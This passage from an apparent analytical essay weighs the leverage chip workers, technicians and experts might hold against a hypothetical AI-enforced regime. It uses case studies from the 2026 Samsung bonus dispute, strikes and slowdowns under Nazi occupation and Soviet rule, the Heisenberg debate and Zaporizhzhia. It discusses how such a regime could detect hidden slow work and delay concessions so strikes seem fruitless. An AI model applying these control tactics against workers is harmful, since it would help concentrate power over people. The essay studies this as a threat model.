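Samsung and the unions signed a deal on the night of May 20, hours before the strike was due to begin. Samsung agreed to create a special bonus for its chip division, funded with 10.5% of the division's operating profit. It will pay this bonus entirely in shares, according to *성과급 갈등, 현금 아닌 자사주로 풀어…삼성전자, 대기업 보상체계 새 기준 던지나* (류, 2026). Employees who make phones, televisions and appliances each got shares worth about 6 million won, or $3,900.

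Reports differ on how much the chip workers will receive. Tech Times puts the average total bonus for 2026 in the memory business at about 567 million won ($367,000). The headline of the South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) has a higher figure. Both are estimates, because the bonus depends on full-year profit.

Reports of the vote on the deal also differ, mainly because they count different groups. In the official joint result on May 27, 46,142 voters, or 73.7%, approved the deal. Approval was 80.6% in the Trans-Company Union, which had many chip workers, and 21.1% in the National Samsung Electronics Union, which had more members outside the chip business. A third union, Donghaeng, had left the joint bargaining team, so its members had no official vote. They rejected the deal by 8,909 to 47 in their union's own poll.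 Adding those votes to the official count would reduce support to about 65%, if nobody voted twice.

The timing suggests that the threat mattered, since Samsung settled on the last evening after months of talks had produced no agreement. But the cost of the strike alone may not explain the settlement, because sitting out one strike might have been cheaper. At the April rally, the union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, said 18 days on strike would cost Samsung 18 trillion won in operating profit. The commission had earlier proposed total bonuses of roughly 40 trillion won, which the union turned down. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Samsung would have paid some bonuses anyway.

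Samsung had other reasons to avoid a strike. It competes with SK Hynix for engineers, and its executives told the union that some customers might stop accepting shipments because they could not be sure of the chips' quality. In Daum's *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns*, an economist said customers who switch suppliers are hard to win back. A regime that made chips only for its own use would have no customers to lose, so the same threat would put less pressure on it.

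Choi has since played down the threat, telling parliament in October that the union had not bargained on the assumption that it would strike (권, 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*). By then the government had said that a strike for such a bonus would be unlawful, so he had good reason to describe the deal as voluntary.

### The union loses its majority

Because of the deal, the Trans-Company Union lost its majority within days. About 18,000 members left, most of them from the phone and appliance business. By June 4 the union had 58,270 members, fewer than the 64,440 it needed to represent a majority of Samsung's staff. The two rival unions grew to more than 20,000 members each. In July, employees from the phone, television and appliance business protested against the gap in bonuses.

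The people who left had a reasonable complaint. Profits from phones and appliances had helped keep Samsung steady when its chip business lost money in 2023, but now chip workers were getting nearly 100 times as much. A regime that bought the loyalty of only its most essential workers could cause a similar quarrel, which would make a joint strike less likely.

However, the chip workers stayed mostly united. In October, 81% of the union members who voted backed a demand to reduce the bonus penalty for chip units that lose money, even though this could change how much each unit received. 황 (2026), in *삼성전자 초기업노조, DS '적자 패널티' 개선안 가결⋯찬성률 81%*, also reports that Choi expected the union to win, in December, the right to bargain alone for 2027. But the divisions at Samsung kept growing. 류 (2026), in *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*, reports that organizers filed in November to set up a sixth and a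 seventh union, and that the leader of the seventh was an official whom the Trans-Company Union had expelled.

### The drivers who did stop work

A few weeks after the Samsung deal, much less specialized workers held up the construction of new fabs. Drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete around Seoul wanted higher fees from the concrete makers. On June 10, 68.3% of voting drivers rejected an offer of 4,200 won (about $3) more per trip, a 5.5% rise.

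The next day, drivers blocked two concrete plants in Pyeongtaek that had planned to deliver 410 cubic meters to Samsung's site there in 19 of their own trucks. The site had to abandon the pour, according to 권 (2026), in *레미콘 갈등 불똥 튄 삼성·하이닉스…반도체 증설 '속도전' 제동 걸리나*. The strike also disrupted SK Hynix's new fabs in Yongin. An industry association cited by Herald Business said the strike delayed about 160,000 cubic meters of concrete across 117 sites run by large construction companies.

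On June 15, the drivers approved a rise of 4,200 won with 65.9% of the vote, according to Boo (2026), *Ready-mix concrete strike called off as union ratifies tentative deal*. The Asia Business Daily's *KRCTU Reaches New 5.5% Increase Agreement... Will the Ready-Mixed Concrete Strike End?* describes the agreement as effectively the same as the one they had rejected. It lasts only eight months, so the drivers can soon try again for a larger rise.

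The chip workers thus won far more by threatening to strike than the drivers did by actually stopping work. One likely reason is that Samsung had record profits and was bargaining with its own staff, whereas the drivers were bargaining with concrete makers while much of the damage fell on chipmakers and builders outside the dispute. Public criticism of the drivers grew, and builders coped for a while by doing other work first.

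### The government narrows the right to strike

Samsung's concession encouraged other workers. By July, unions at Hyundai Motor, a shipbuilder and a telecom company were demanding bonuses that in some cases were 30% of profit or more, and Hyundai's assembly workers had held a three-day partial strike, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). A regime deciding whether to concede to one group of workers would have to take into account that others may make similar demands.

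On September 3, less than four months after the deal, the labor ministry responded with guidance that employers do not have to bargain over bonuses set as a share of company profit. Unions can still demand bonuses set as a fixed sum or a percentage of basic pay. Five days later, the labor minister told an interviewer that a strike for Samsung's bonus would have been illegal under the guidance (박, 2026, *김영훈 "삼성전자 '영업익 N% 성과급' 요구, 쟁의 땐 불법"*). The guidance does not undo Samsung's existing deal or bind the courts. One of South Korea's two main union federations called the distinction between types of bonus arbitrary, while business groups wanted tighter limits.

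Another part of the guidance may matter more for maintainers. The Korea Herald reports that employers do not have to bargain over the decision itself to introduce robots or AI, although Hyundai's union had insisted that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement." Workers can demand talks only once they can reasonably expect specific changes to their jobs. Samsung, which plans unmanned fabs, could therefore decide to automate without its unions' consent. If the courts agree with the ministry, workers could lawfully strike over the effects of automation but not to prevent it. They might have much less leverage by the time those effects were clear.

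### Money, and one question about a factory

Samsung's workers did not ask for political change. They came closest in July, when the Trans-Company Union wanted a say in a planned chip complex in the southwest, part of the government's effort to spread industry beyond Seoul. The union proposed talks with the company and the government, and wanted to include the project in future bargaining. President Lee told his cabinet that the complex should not become a subject of industrial action, and the labor ministry said the investment decision itself was not open to bargaining.

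The dispute is therefore good evidence that chip workers can win money from a company during a shortage, but much weaker evidence that they could win limits on how a government uses its power. Samsung could settle the dispute by paying workers out of its record profits, but a ruler could not meet a political demand with money.

An AI-enforced regime would also have harsher tools than Lee's government. It would not need a judge to grant an injunction or a minister to justify emergency arbitration, and it could jail union leaders instead of fining them. But these measures work only if the workers then do their jobs properly. The Suwon court required the same staffing and "duty of care" during a strike as before it, but it is much harder to check whether workers are careful than whether they show up.

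## Slowdowns and sabotage under occupation and dictatorship

Where a strike can lead to prison or death, workers often do less work instead of striking. They may work slowly, take little care, call in sick or work to rule. A few damage the equipment they are supposed to look after. A ruler can see a strike at once, but has to detect a slowdown and work out who is behind it before punishing anyone.

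### Easier to start, harder to turn into a demand

Strikers have to trust each other before seeing anyone else act. If 10 of a data center's 100 technicians walk out, the regime can arrest all 10 by evening. If the same 10 each do a fifth less work, the site loses 2% of its labor, and the loss looks like a run of difficult repairs. Each technician can start slowing down alone and stop when it gets too dangerous, and their efforts add up even if none of them knows about the others.

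Work-to-rule protects workers differently, because they can say they are only doing as they were told. It slows production because written rules never cover everything a job requires. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who sometimes brought traffic to a standstill by obeying the traffic code exactly. But a work-to-rule has little effect unless many people join in, so it is easy to see and needs almost as much coordination as a strike. A ruler can also respond by changing the rules.

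Secrecy also makes it hard to bargain. A government that gives in to strikers expects them to go back to work. In a hidden slowdown, nobody can state terms or promise that the slowdown will end without admitting to it. The regime could bear the full loss from conceding, *C*, and still suffer the monthly losses, *L*. Hidden resistance is therefore better at defeating a ruler's new demands than at winning concessions. If longer hours or higher targets produce little extra work, the ruler may eventually drop them.

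### Coal in occupied France

Miners in northern France, whose coalfield had supplied 60% of the country's coal, tried both hidden and open resistance after the German invasion of 1940. In early 1941, the mining companies added half an hour to the working day, and miners at one pit after another responded by arriving half an hour late and lingering over meals, according to Cushion's *The 1941 Miners Strike in Northern France*. When the authorities threatened to punish them, the slowdown moved to another pit. It ended after German soldiers began arriving by the lorryload and arresting miners at random, which did not require finding out who was responsible.

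The open strike began on 27 May 1941, at a pit where the company was introducing team-based pay. Dejonghe (1987), in *Chronique de la grève des mineurs du Nord/Pas-de-Calais*, follows the strike day by day. By 4 June, 80% of the coalfield's miners had stopped work. They wanted higher wages, more food and soap, and the release of arrested colleagues.

The mining companies gave the Germans lists of names. Many known leaders had already gone into hiding, so the Germans often arrested ordinary workers, and Dejonghe argues that they chose people at random to spread fear. The Germans also stopped special rations for strikers and ordered the companies to hold back wages for the second half of May until the third day after work resumed. These measures reduced *W*, the time the workers could hold out, when shopkeepers were already beginning to refuse credit.

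Coal stocks protected the Germans unevenly. In the north, Belgian coal and the stocks at the pits kept power stations and steelworks going. Paris had to cut its gas consumption on 4 June, although the railways and coal-fired power stations still had about a month's supply. The next day, the German commander in Paris sent an alarmed telegram asking his counterpart in Brussels to end the strike as soon as possible.

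The miners went back to work on 9 June. Cushion puts the loss at 460,000 tonnes of coal, or four to five days of normal output. The authorities arrested 450 people and deported 270 of them to concentration camps in Germany, where 130 died or disappeared. About a week after the strike, the Germans announced extra food, clothing and soap for miners, and the French government in Vichy raised their wages.

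According to Dejonghe, the German commander's instructions during the strike were to delay any improvement in rations so that nobody would connect it with the strike. The Germans could then deal with a grievance without teaching other workers that strikes succeed. An AI-enforced regime could use the same approach to make conceding less risky.

The coalfield's output kept falling after the strike. Between 1939 and 1943, the number of miners rose from 94,000 to 140,000, but average daily output fell from 107,000 to 87,000 tonnes, so output per miner dropped by about 45%. If the miners of 1943 had each produced as much as those of 1939, they would have dug roughly 72,000 more tonnes a day. At that rate, the coalfield lost as much coal in less than seven working days as in the whole 1941 strike.

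Resistance can explain only part of this shortfall. Cushion attributes it to discontent and poor diets. Much of the equipment was also in bad condition, and a workforce that had grown by half must have included many beginners. The 45% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of deliberate slowdowns, which may have been far smaller.

The Germans ordered miners to work on Sundays from September 1943 to make up the lost output. They withdrew the order after strikes at 11 pits and a huge rise in absenteeism elsewhere. When they tried again in October, 50,000 miners went on strike until 20 October, despite 800 arrests. The Germans dropped Sunday work again and agreed to an 18% wage rise, though they sent 65 of the arrested miners to camps. Absenteeism had helped the miners defeat a new demand, but they got the wage rise only after an open strike. Germany was also losing the war by then, so it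 had less time to wait for a dispute to end.

### Telling resistance from hunger

Near the end of the war, Germany was holding almost 9 million forced laborers on its own territory, according to *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (Spoerer, 2010). Its farms and factories could not have kept up production after 1942 without foreign workers. These workers had good reason to resist, but they had almost no leverage because they spoke many languages, lived mostly in camps and could not organize openly.

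Their productivity was often very low:

| Workers | Output compared with a regular German worker | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war in Ruhr coal mines, First World War | 32% | Jopp |
| Concentration camp prisoners in factories, Second World War | 40–60% | Spoerer |
| Concentration camp prisoners in construction, Second World War | About a third | Spoerer |

The first figure comes from Jopp (2021), in *War, Coal, and Forced Labor*, and the other two from Spoerer (2020), in *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?*. The missing output isn't a reliable measure of resistance, because many of these people were starving. A Nuremberg trial document reproduced by the Mazal Library states that Russian workers were fed so little in 1941–42 that it was almost impossible to put them to work. Industry groups protested, and the authorities gradually raised the rations from early 1943.

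Experiments with food can separate hunger from the other causes of prisoners' low output. By 1943, German researchers had found that when Soviet prisoners of war received more food, their output rose by a larger proportion than their rations. Suppose a prisoner produces 40% of a normal worker's output, and 70% once he has enough to eat. Hunger then accounts for 30 of the 60 missing percentage points, and illness, poor tools, lack of training and deliberate slowness together account for the other 30. The test is imperfect because a prisoner might also work harder in return for better food.

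Force was a poor substitute for food. Jopp finds that violence was not a powerful incentive for prisoners of war in the Ruhr mines.

Companies could still gain from workers who produced so little. Spoerer's 2020 paper estimates how productive camp prisoners had to be for a company to break even on them. In March 1944, a metalworking company paid the SS, which ran the camps, about 0.55 Reichsmarks an hour for a skilled prisoner, while a skilled German cost it 1.21. The company broke even if the prisoner produced 45% as much as the German, and on Spoerer's estimates he probably produced at least that. In civil engineering, an unskilled prisoner had to produce 53% as much as a German but managed only about a third, and companies still used prisoners because they could not get Germans. A regime that had no better technicians might likewise keep slow ones at work for years.

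Companies also found ways to punish workers without losing them for long. The Gestapo ran "work education camps", where conditions were roughly as bad as in concentration camps, but most prisoners stayed no more than three to eight weeks and then usually returned to their old jobs. Spoerer (2010) writes that companies expected the sight of these badly mistreated people to discipline the other workers, and that it doubtless did to some extent. Hunger also divided the workers. Theft and betrayal were common in the camps, which would have made it dangerous to plan anything with a stranger.

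Skill gave some prisoners in Nazi Germany a little protection. Companies trained the prisoners they used in production, which made them harder to replace than prisoners on building sites. Spoerer (2002), in *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime*, cites this as one reason why far fewer of them died. It did not let them bargain over how Germany was run.

How easily workers could slow down also depended on the type of work. *Fordism and Unfree Labour* (Hachtmann 2010) calls the assembly line a "technology of domination" as well as a way of organizing production. On a line, a supervisor can see at once who has fallen behind. An engineer looking for an unfamiliar fault has no fixed pace to keep, so maintainers would have more room to hold back than most factory workers did.

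### The attack on the Belgian grid

Sabotage can do more damage in one night than slow work does in months. On 15 January 1944, the Belgian resistance network Groupe G made a coordinated attack on the country's high-voltage grid, causing a massive blackout. Jean Burgers, one of the group's founders, worked for an electricity company. The German occupiers estimated that repairs would take ten million hours of work, according to *Jean Burgers*, from the Brussels university VUB. That is a year's work for 5,000 people at 2,000 hours each.

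This figure is less precise than it sounds. It measures the labor needed for repairs, not how long factories stood idle or how much military production Germany lost. An earlier version of the VUB page gives the same number without naming who estimated it.

The attack also required organization that a slowdown does not. Burgers and his colleagues had to recruit people, keep them secret and have them act at the same time. The Germans launched an intense manhunt, arrested Burgers two months later and hanged him at Buchenwald in September 1944, the same month that Allied armies liberated most of Belgium.

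Without those armies, the occupation could have continued despite such attacks. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) compares Germany's occupations in both world wars with the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concludes that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. Resistance made this more expensive, but usually not enough to make the invaders give up.

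A blackout also hurts the public, as Northern Ireland's strikers found in 1974. Saboteurs have the further problem that they cannot switch the power back on in return for a concession. The regime has to repair the damage whether or not it gives in, so saboteurs can bargain only by threatening another attack. A regime would depend more on its technicians during the repairs, but it would also have a new reason to guard them closely.

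### Slack work in peacetime

Slow work has more time to take effect under a dictatorship that lasts for decades. The best-known study of such resistance, James Scott's *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), draws on about two years he spent among rice farmers in a Malaysian village at the end of the 1970s. Open protest was rare, but poor villagers resisted richer ones and the state by dragging their feet, pretending not to understand, stealing small amounts and spreading gossip. Scott compares the combined effect of many such acts to a coral reef, which tiny creatures build without any plan but which can wreck a ship.

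In one of his examples, farmers who owed the state a religious tax on their rice harvest understated how much they grew or handed over poor grain, and ended up paying only a small fraction of the tax. They needed no organization for this, and the government made little effort to stop them. In another, poorer villagers had less success against combine harvesters, which by 1980 had taken over most of the region's rice harvest and with it much of the villagers' paid work. Groups of women hinted that they might not plant rice for farmers who hired the machines. The farmers let it be known that they could bring in workers from elsewhere, and the women gave way.

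The villagers could withhold rice that the state had to collect from them, but refusing to work gave them no leverage where machines and outsiders could replace them. Hidden resistance can make up for weak coordination, but it does not make workers harder to replace.

Soviet factory workers were in a stronger position because labor was scarce. In *Soviet Workers and Stalinist Industrialization* (1986), the historian Donald Filtzer argues that Stalin's government destroyed workers' ability to defend themselves collectively, so they defended themselves individually by changing jobs often, missing shifts, working slowly and paying little attention to quality. The government responded with harsh laws. From June 1940, workers could go to prison for leaving a job without permission, and those who arrived more than 20 minutes late could lose up to a quarter of their pay for six months.

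Many managers protected their workers from these rules. They needed the workers' cooperation to meet production targets, especially in the rush at the end of each month, so they often overlooked lateness or found ways to pay more than the official rate. Filtzer sees this bargain as a lasting source of waste in the Soviet economy. But he also describes long delays caused by broken machines and missing materials. The production figures would have looked much the same whether workers were waiting for parts or avoiding effort, and many who avoided effort were probably just tired or badly paid.

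The bargain depended on human managers who had their own reasons to hide the truth from Moscow. An AI-enforced regime might have few such managers, and AI might detect slow work more reliably than they did. But Soviet workers kept much of their control over the pace of work for half a century, even through periods of severe repression. The state survived until 1991, and by then miners were striking openly.

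Jeffrey Kopstein's *Chipping Away at the State* (1996) makes a stronger claim about East Germany, that workers' everyday resistance helped to bring down the regime in the long run. In 1953, the government raised work quotas by at least 10%, which meant more work for the same pay. Building workers in East Berlin walked out on 16 June. The government withdrew the increase that day, but the protests spread to hundreds of towns on 17 June, and Soviet tanks put them down.

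The uprising failed, but it gave workers some leverage because East Germany's leaders feared another one. For decades the leaders avoided or abandoned changes to quotas, wages and prices that might have provoked it. Workers kept up the pressure with grumbling, slow work and local disputes. In Kopstein's view, this left the state unable to carry out the reforms its economy needed. Even with enough soldiers and informers to prevent another revolt, the government could not make people work much harder.

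The Berlin Wall did not fall until 36 years after the uprising, following mass demonstrations, a wave of emigration and Moscow's decision not to send in troops again. Central planning and foreign debt had also damaged the economy. Slow work may have helped weaken the regime, but nobody can say that it would have survived if people had worked harder.

These cases suggest that maintainers could keep an AI-enforced regime from getting as much computing as it wanted. This would matter most if the regime had a rival. But because robots are improving, the maintainers could not count on having the 36 years that passed in East Germany.

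The East German example also suggests that hidden resistance works better when rulers fear it could become open. The German occupiers of France likewise dropped Sunday work when they faced both absenteeism and strikes. An AI-enforced regime that was confident it could defeat any uprising would have less reason to make concessions to workers who slowed down.

### Zaporizhzhia's technicians since 2022

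The closest modern parallel to maintainers under a hostile regime is the staff of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine. The plant is Europe's largest, with six reactors, and employed about 11,000 people before Russia's full-scale invasion. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022 but needed the Ukrainian operators to run it, so the operators kept working their shifts under armed occupation.

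In October 2022, Russia declared the plant its property and set up a new company to operate it. The new management pressed employees to sign contracts with the company. Some signed, others refused, and thousands left for territory under Ukrainian control. Russian forces also detained some employees, including the director, Ihor Murashov. They seized him at the end of September and released him a few days later, and he did not return to his post.

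From February 2024, the Russian management barred employees who still refused to sign. At about that time, the plant told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that the new company employed 4,500 people and was considering 940 more applications. Even if the company accepted all of them, the plant would have just under half its prewar workforce. Russia sent specialists from its own nuclear plants to fill some of the gaps. The IAEA, which has kept inspectors at the site since September 2022, has repeatedly raised concerns about staffing and maintenance.

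The last working reactor stopped supplying the grid in September 2022, and all six were still shut down at the end of 2025. Shut-down reactors need cooling and regular checks, but far fewer staff than reactors producing power. Russia could therefore keep the plant stable with a reduced workforce, but got no electricity from it.

It is hard to say how much the missing staff contributed to this. Fighting repeatedly damaged the power lines. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied the plant's cooling water, and workers had to drill wells for a new supply. In autumn 2025, the plant relied on diesel generators for about a month after losing all outside power. Russia would have struggled to restart the reactors under these conditions even with a full and willing workforce.

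The refusals deprived Russia of a great deal of experience, but they won no concessions, and Russia kept the plant. Each employee could refuse without waiting for a majority, although doing so openly took courage. The operators who stayed had little room to work badly, because an accident could have contaminated the town where they and their families lived. Data center technicians would usually have more freedom to let repairs pile up, since an idle server does not endanger people nearby.

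Russia also had thousands of people who already knew how the plant's reactors worked, because it uses the same Soviet design at home. An AI-enforced regime might lack this advantage, since ASML's engineers have no counterparts elsewhere.

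## Scientists and engineers who held back their expertise

When few people can do an engineer's job, few can tell whether she is doing it badly. If she spends a week on a faulty EUV machine and finds nothing, the fault may be hard to find, or she may have found it on the first day and kept quiet. A ruler who can't judge her work can't tell which is true. Economists call this the hidden-effort problem. It is worse for expert work than for coal mining, because anyone can weigh a miner's daily output and compare it with another miner's.

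### What makes holding back worth the risk

An expert who dislikes a regime gains something by holding back, because she saves herself effort and avoids helping people she opposes. She also risks punishment. But a ruler who can't judge her work may punish her for an honest failure too, so what matters is how much holding back adds to the risk. She will do her best only if:

(*p* − *f*) × *F* > *G*

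- *G* is what she gains by holding back.
- *F* is what she loses if the regime punishes her, including her pay.
- *p* is the chance of punishment if she holds back.
- *f* is the chance of punishment if she does her best.

Suppose an engineer values holding back her expertise at 10 units. If punished, she would lose 100 units, 20 in pay and 80 from the time in prison.

| How the regime judges her work | *p* | *f* | Expected cost of holding back | Her choice |
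|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its inspectors understand the work | 30% | 0% | 30 | Does her best |
| Its inspectors rarely notice anything | 5% | 0% | 5 | Holds back |
| It punishes most failures, whatever the cause | 60% | 55% | 5 | Holds back |

Without better inspectors, the regime would have to raise *F* above 200 to change her mind. It could make prison more than twice as bad, or raise her pay from 20 to more than 120 so that she had more to lose.

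*In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) applies a similar model to workers under Stalin. In the model, the state must pay workers more to stop them shirking when it is less likely to catch them, and can pay them less when its prison camps are harsher. Miller and Smith argue that fear of the camps held down wages across the Soviet economy, regardless of what the prisoners produced. But the threat of a harsh camp does little to motivate an expert who is almost as likely to be sent there if she does her best as if she shirks.

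### When every accident is sabotage

Soviet engineers faced that danger from 1928, when prosecutors announced that they had found a conspiracy in the coal mines around Shakhty, in the Donbass. The secret police had invented the plot and accused 53 engineers and technicians of "wrecking", according to the encyclopedia entry *Shakhty Trial*. The alleged acts included wasting money, raising costs and lowering the quality of production, all of which also happen in badly run mines. The court sentenced 11 of the accused to death, and the state shot five of them, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia’s century of scientific autarky*. Fitzpatrick (2009) argues in *The ‘great turning-point’ of 1928–1929* that the engineers were essentially on trial as representatives of a class, not as individuals.

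The trial gave other engineers good reason to hide problems. An engineer who reported a cracked pump might have to explain why she had not prevented the crack, and one who tried a new method could expect to be blamed if it failed. It was safer to follow instructions and say nothing. Nobody can count the faults that went unreported, but a ruler who punishes bad news should expect to hear less of it, including reports he needs to keep his machines running.

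Miller and Smith point out that the campaign against specialists also undermined the government's drive to discipline ordinary workers, because managers and engineers were the people who monitored them. By 1932 Stalin had reversed the policy and declared that specialists trained before the revolution could be trusted. Later in the 1930s, however, the secret police arrested scientists and engineers in large numbers.

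### Did Heisenberg hold back?

The best-known claim that an expert secretly withheld his skill concerns Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in Germany's wartime uranium project. German Army Ordnance recruited him in September 1939 to help find out whether nuclear fission had military uses. In June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had, according to German History in Documents and Images. Germany then gave up on a bomb, though the physicists kept trying to build a reactor.

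The journalist Thomas Powers argues in his book *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg kept the bomb from Hitler by stressing how expensive and difficult it would be. He defended this view against the historian Paul Lawrence Rose in The New York Review of Books in October 2000. His best evidence is a warning from one of Heisenberg's colleagues that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as possible. The refugee physicist Fritz Reiche carried it to the United States in April 1941. Two other informants, in 1939 and 1943, reported that German physicists were reluctant or deliberately raising difficulties. Powers accepts that all three sources might have been misled.

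Rose thinks Heisenberg got the physics wrong. A bomb needs a minimum amount, or critical mass, of the rare isotope uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but Rose says Heisenberg's 1940 calculation gave a figure in tons, which would have made a bomb impractical. Powers replies that Heisenberg knew the right figure early in the war. The chemist Otto Hahn remembered him saying 50 kilograms, and in 1942 Heisenberg indicated with his hands that a bomb's core would be about the size of a pineapple. Powers thinks Heisenberg later gave the larger figure to discourage people who wanted to build a bomb.

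The historian Mark Walker rejects both explanations. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), he holds that German officials and scientists thought nobody could develop a bomb in time to affect a war they expected to win quickly, and that the scientists did not conspire to stop Hitler from getting one. Walker and Rose, the two critics of Powers, also disagree with each other. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* defends Rose and accuses Walker of leaving out evidence of the critical-mass mistake, including an interview Walker himself conducted.

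The German scientists themselves disagreed about whether they had wanted to build a bomb. Britain held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 to January 1946, and secretly recorded their conversations through microphones in the walls. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes their disbelief when they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August. Heisenberg said that in spring 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists did not want to succeed. Hahn did not believe this, and Erich Bagge, another of the ten, said that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

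Those replies are strong evidence against a joint plan to hold back, because at least some of the scientists would have known about it. They are much weaker evidence about Heisenberg's private wishes. He said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to work on a reactor instead of a bomb, but by then he had good reason to distance himself from Hitler. Physics Today notes that the British transcribed only what they considered important and reused the recording disks, and that most of the text survives only in English translation.

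The Farm Hall transcripts support Rose on critical mass. Heisenberg again put the figure in tons after the war, when he no longer had a German bomb to prevent. A week later he presented a better but still inaccurate calculation. Powers has to assume that Heisenberg was keeping up a pretense in front of colleagues who had wanted to build the bomb. But the 1941 message still needs explaining, because it dates from long before anyone needed an excuse for failing.

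In Gottstein's view, which falls between these positions, Heisenberg found that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, never worked out a precise critical mass, and was relieved that he did not have to choose between building a bomb and refusing. An expert can thus deny a ruler a great deal without sabotaging anything, just by not recommending a project.

Historians have studied these men for decades and still disagree about whether Heisenberg did his best, so Speer could hardly have known in 1942. Even if Heisenberg did hold back, he may not have changed the result. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of Germany's failure to build a bomb. An honest adviser could also have told Speer that a bomb would take too long.

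### Designers who delivered under guard

Soviet engineers designed successful bombers in prison during the Second World War. The secret police put them to work in prison design bureaus known as *sharashki*. In one of these, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led 150 specialists, and HistoryNet credits them with two successful bombers, the Pe-2 and the Tu-2. The first combat unit to fly the Tu-2 reported that it performed very well, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*.

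Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, came to Tupolev's bureau from a labor camp and helped design the Tu-2. After his release in 1944, he returned to rocket engines. In August 1957, he and his team were preparing to launch the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The state had only just cleared him of the crimes for which it had imprisoned him in 1938, according to *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019).

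The authorities can hardly have believed all their own charges. Leonid Kerber, another of Tupolev's engineers, was sentenced to eight years in a labor camp for sabotage in 1938, according to the Iofe Foundation's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*. By early 1940 the secret police had him working on military aircraft. They freed him in May 1941, and he stayed at the bureau as an ordinary employee. The police even arrested some people for their skills. David-Fox's *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (2016) cites research by the historian Asif Siddiqi on geologists whom the police "recruited" this way for mining projects.

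The hidden-effort model may explain why these prisoners worked well. They had a lot to lose, since they got enough to eat in the design bureau and could hope for release if they succeeded, while the alternative was a camp where many people died. Their results were also easy to check, because someone who knows nothing about aerodynamics can still see whether a bomber reaches the speed Stalin ordered. And after Germany invaded in June 1941, many of the designers probably wanted the aircraft to succeed. But the famous aircraft are the successes, and historians would find it hard to tell whether a poor design was deliberate, so nobody knows how much other prisoners held back.

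The Soviet Union also got what it wanted from German rocket engineers. In October 1946 it put them on trains to the USSR, giving them little or no choice. A year later, a joint team launched eleven A-4 (V-2) rockets, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. The A-4 had already flown thousands of times, so the Germans could not plausibly claim it was impossible to build. Soviet engineers worked alongside them and learned what they knew. In *Rockets and People*, Chertok, a member of Korolev's team, recalls that the team quickly outgrew German technology.

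By the mid-1950s, the Soviet government was sending the German engineers home, and Western intelligence services then interviewed them. According to Siddiqi (2008), *Soviet rocket man was known in West*, the engineers supplied most of the West's information about Soviet rocketry in that decade. They could no longer withhold anything the Soviet program needed, but they could still tell others what they had seen.

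### Kapitsa leaves the bomb project

Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's most famous physicists, openly withdrew from its atomic bomb project. He had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when the Soviet government stopped him from leaving the country after a visit in 1934. Even with him in the country, the government could not get useful research out of him without a laboratory. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) describes how it founded an institute for him and bought his equipment from Cambridge.

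Kapitsa's expertise later helped to save a colleague. The secret police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in April 1938, and Kapitsa protested to Stalin the same day without success. A year later he told the premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he needed Landau to explain strange behavior he had found in liquid helium. The police released Landau soon afterwards, once Kapitsa had vouched for him in writing. Holloway, who tells this story in The New York Review of Books (1990), notes that the work on helium later won both men Nobel Prizes. Kapitsa won the concession by showing how useful one prisoner could be. He did not threaten to stop work or ask for any change in how Stalin ruled.

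In August 1945, Kapitsa joined the committee in charge of the bomb, under Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry. He wrote to Stalin in October and November asking to leave. He complained that Beria had the conductor's baton but did not understand the score. Kozhevnikov thinks the resignation may have been a bid for more control, since Kapitsa also objected that he felt responsible for the whole project but could not run it his way. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, remembered him as declining military work, according to Time's *Special Section*. But Holloway finds no moral objection to the bomb in the letters, and Kapitsa later worked on energy beams to defend against aircraft and missiles.

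Stalin released Kapitsa from the project in December 1945. Beria asked permission to arrest him, but Stalin refused and promised to remove him instead. A commission then condemned Kapitsa's method of producing oxygen, and in August 1946 Stalin signed a decree dismissing him from his own institute. Kapitsa did what research he could in a small laboratory at his country house and did not get the institute back until 1955.

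The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 without Kapitsa. The project already had a scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, and its managers often gave similar tasks to two separate groups and compared the results. Kapitsa considered this wasteful, but it meant that neither group could easily hold back effort and blame the difficulty of the problem. He also wanted a cheaper and quicker route than copying the Americans, but copying had a great advantage for officials who did not understand physics. They knew after Hiroshima that a bomb could be built, so scientists could not convince them that it was impossible.

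### What Germany lost when scientists left

An expert who leaves can't hide it, but the regime can no longer force him to work. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others it considered politically unacceptable, and many went abroad. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compares the effect of these dismissals with that of the wartime bombing of scientific facilities. He measures the effects in standard deviations, a standard unit of how much output normally varies:

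| Loss | Effect on scientific output at first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
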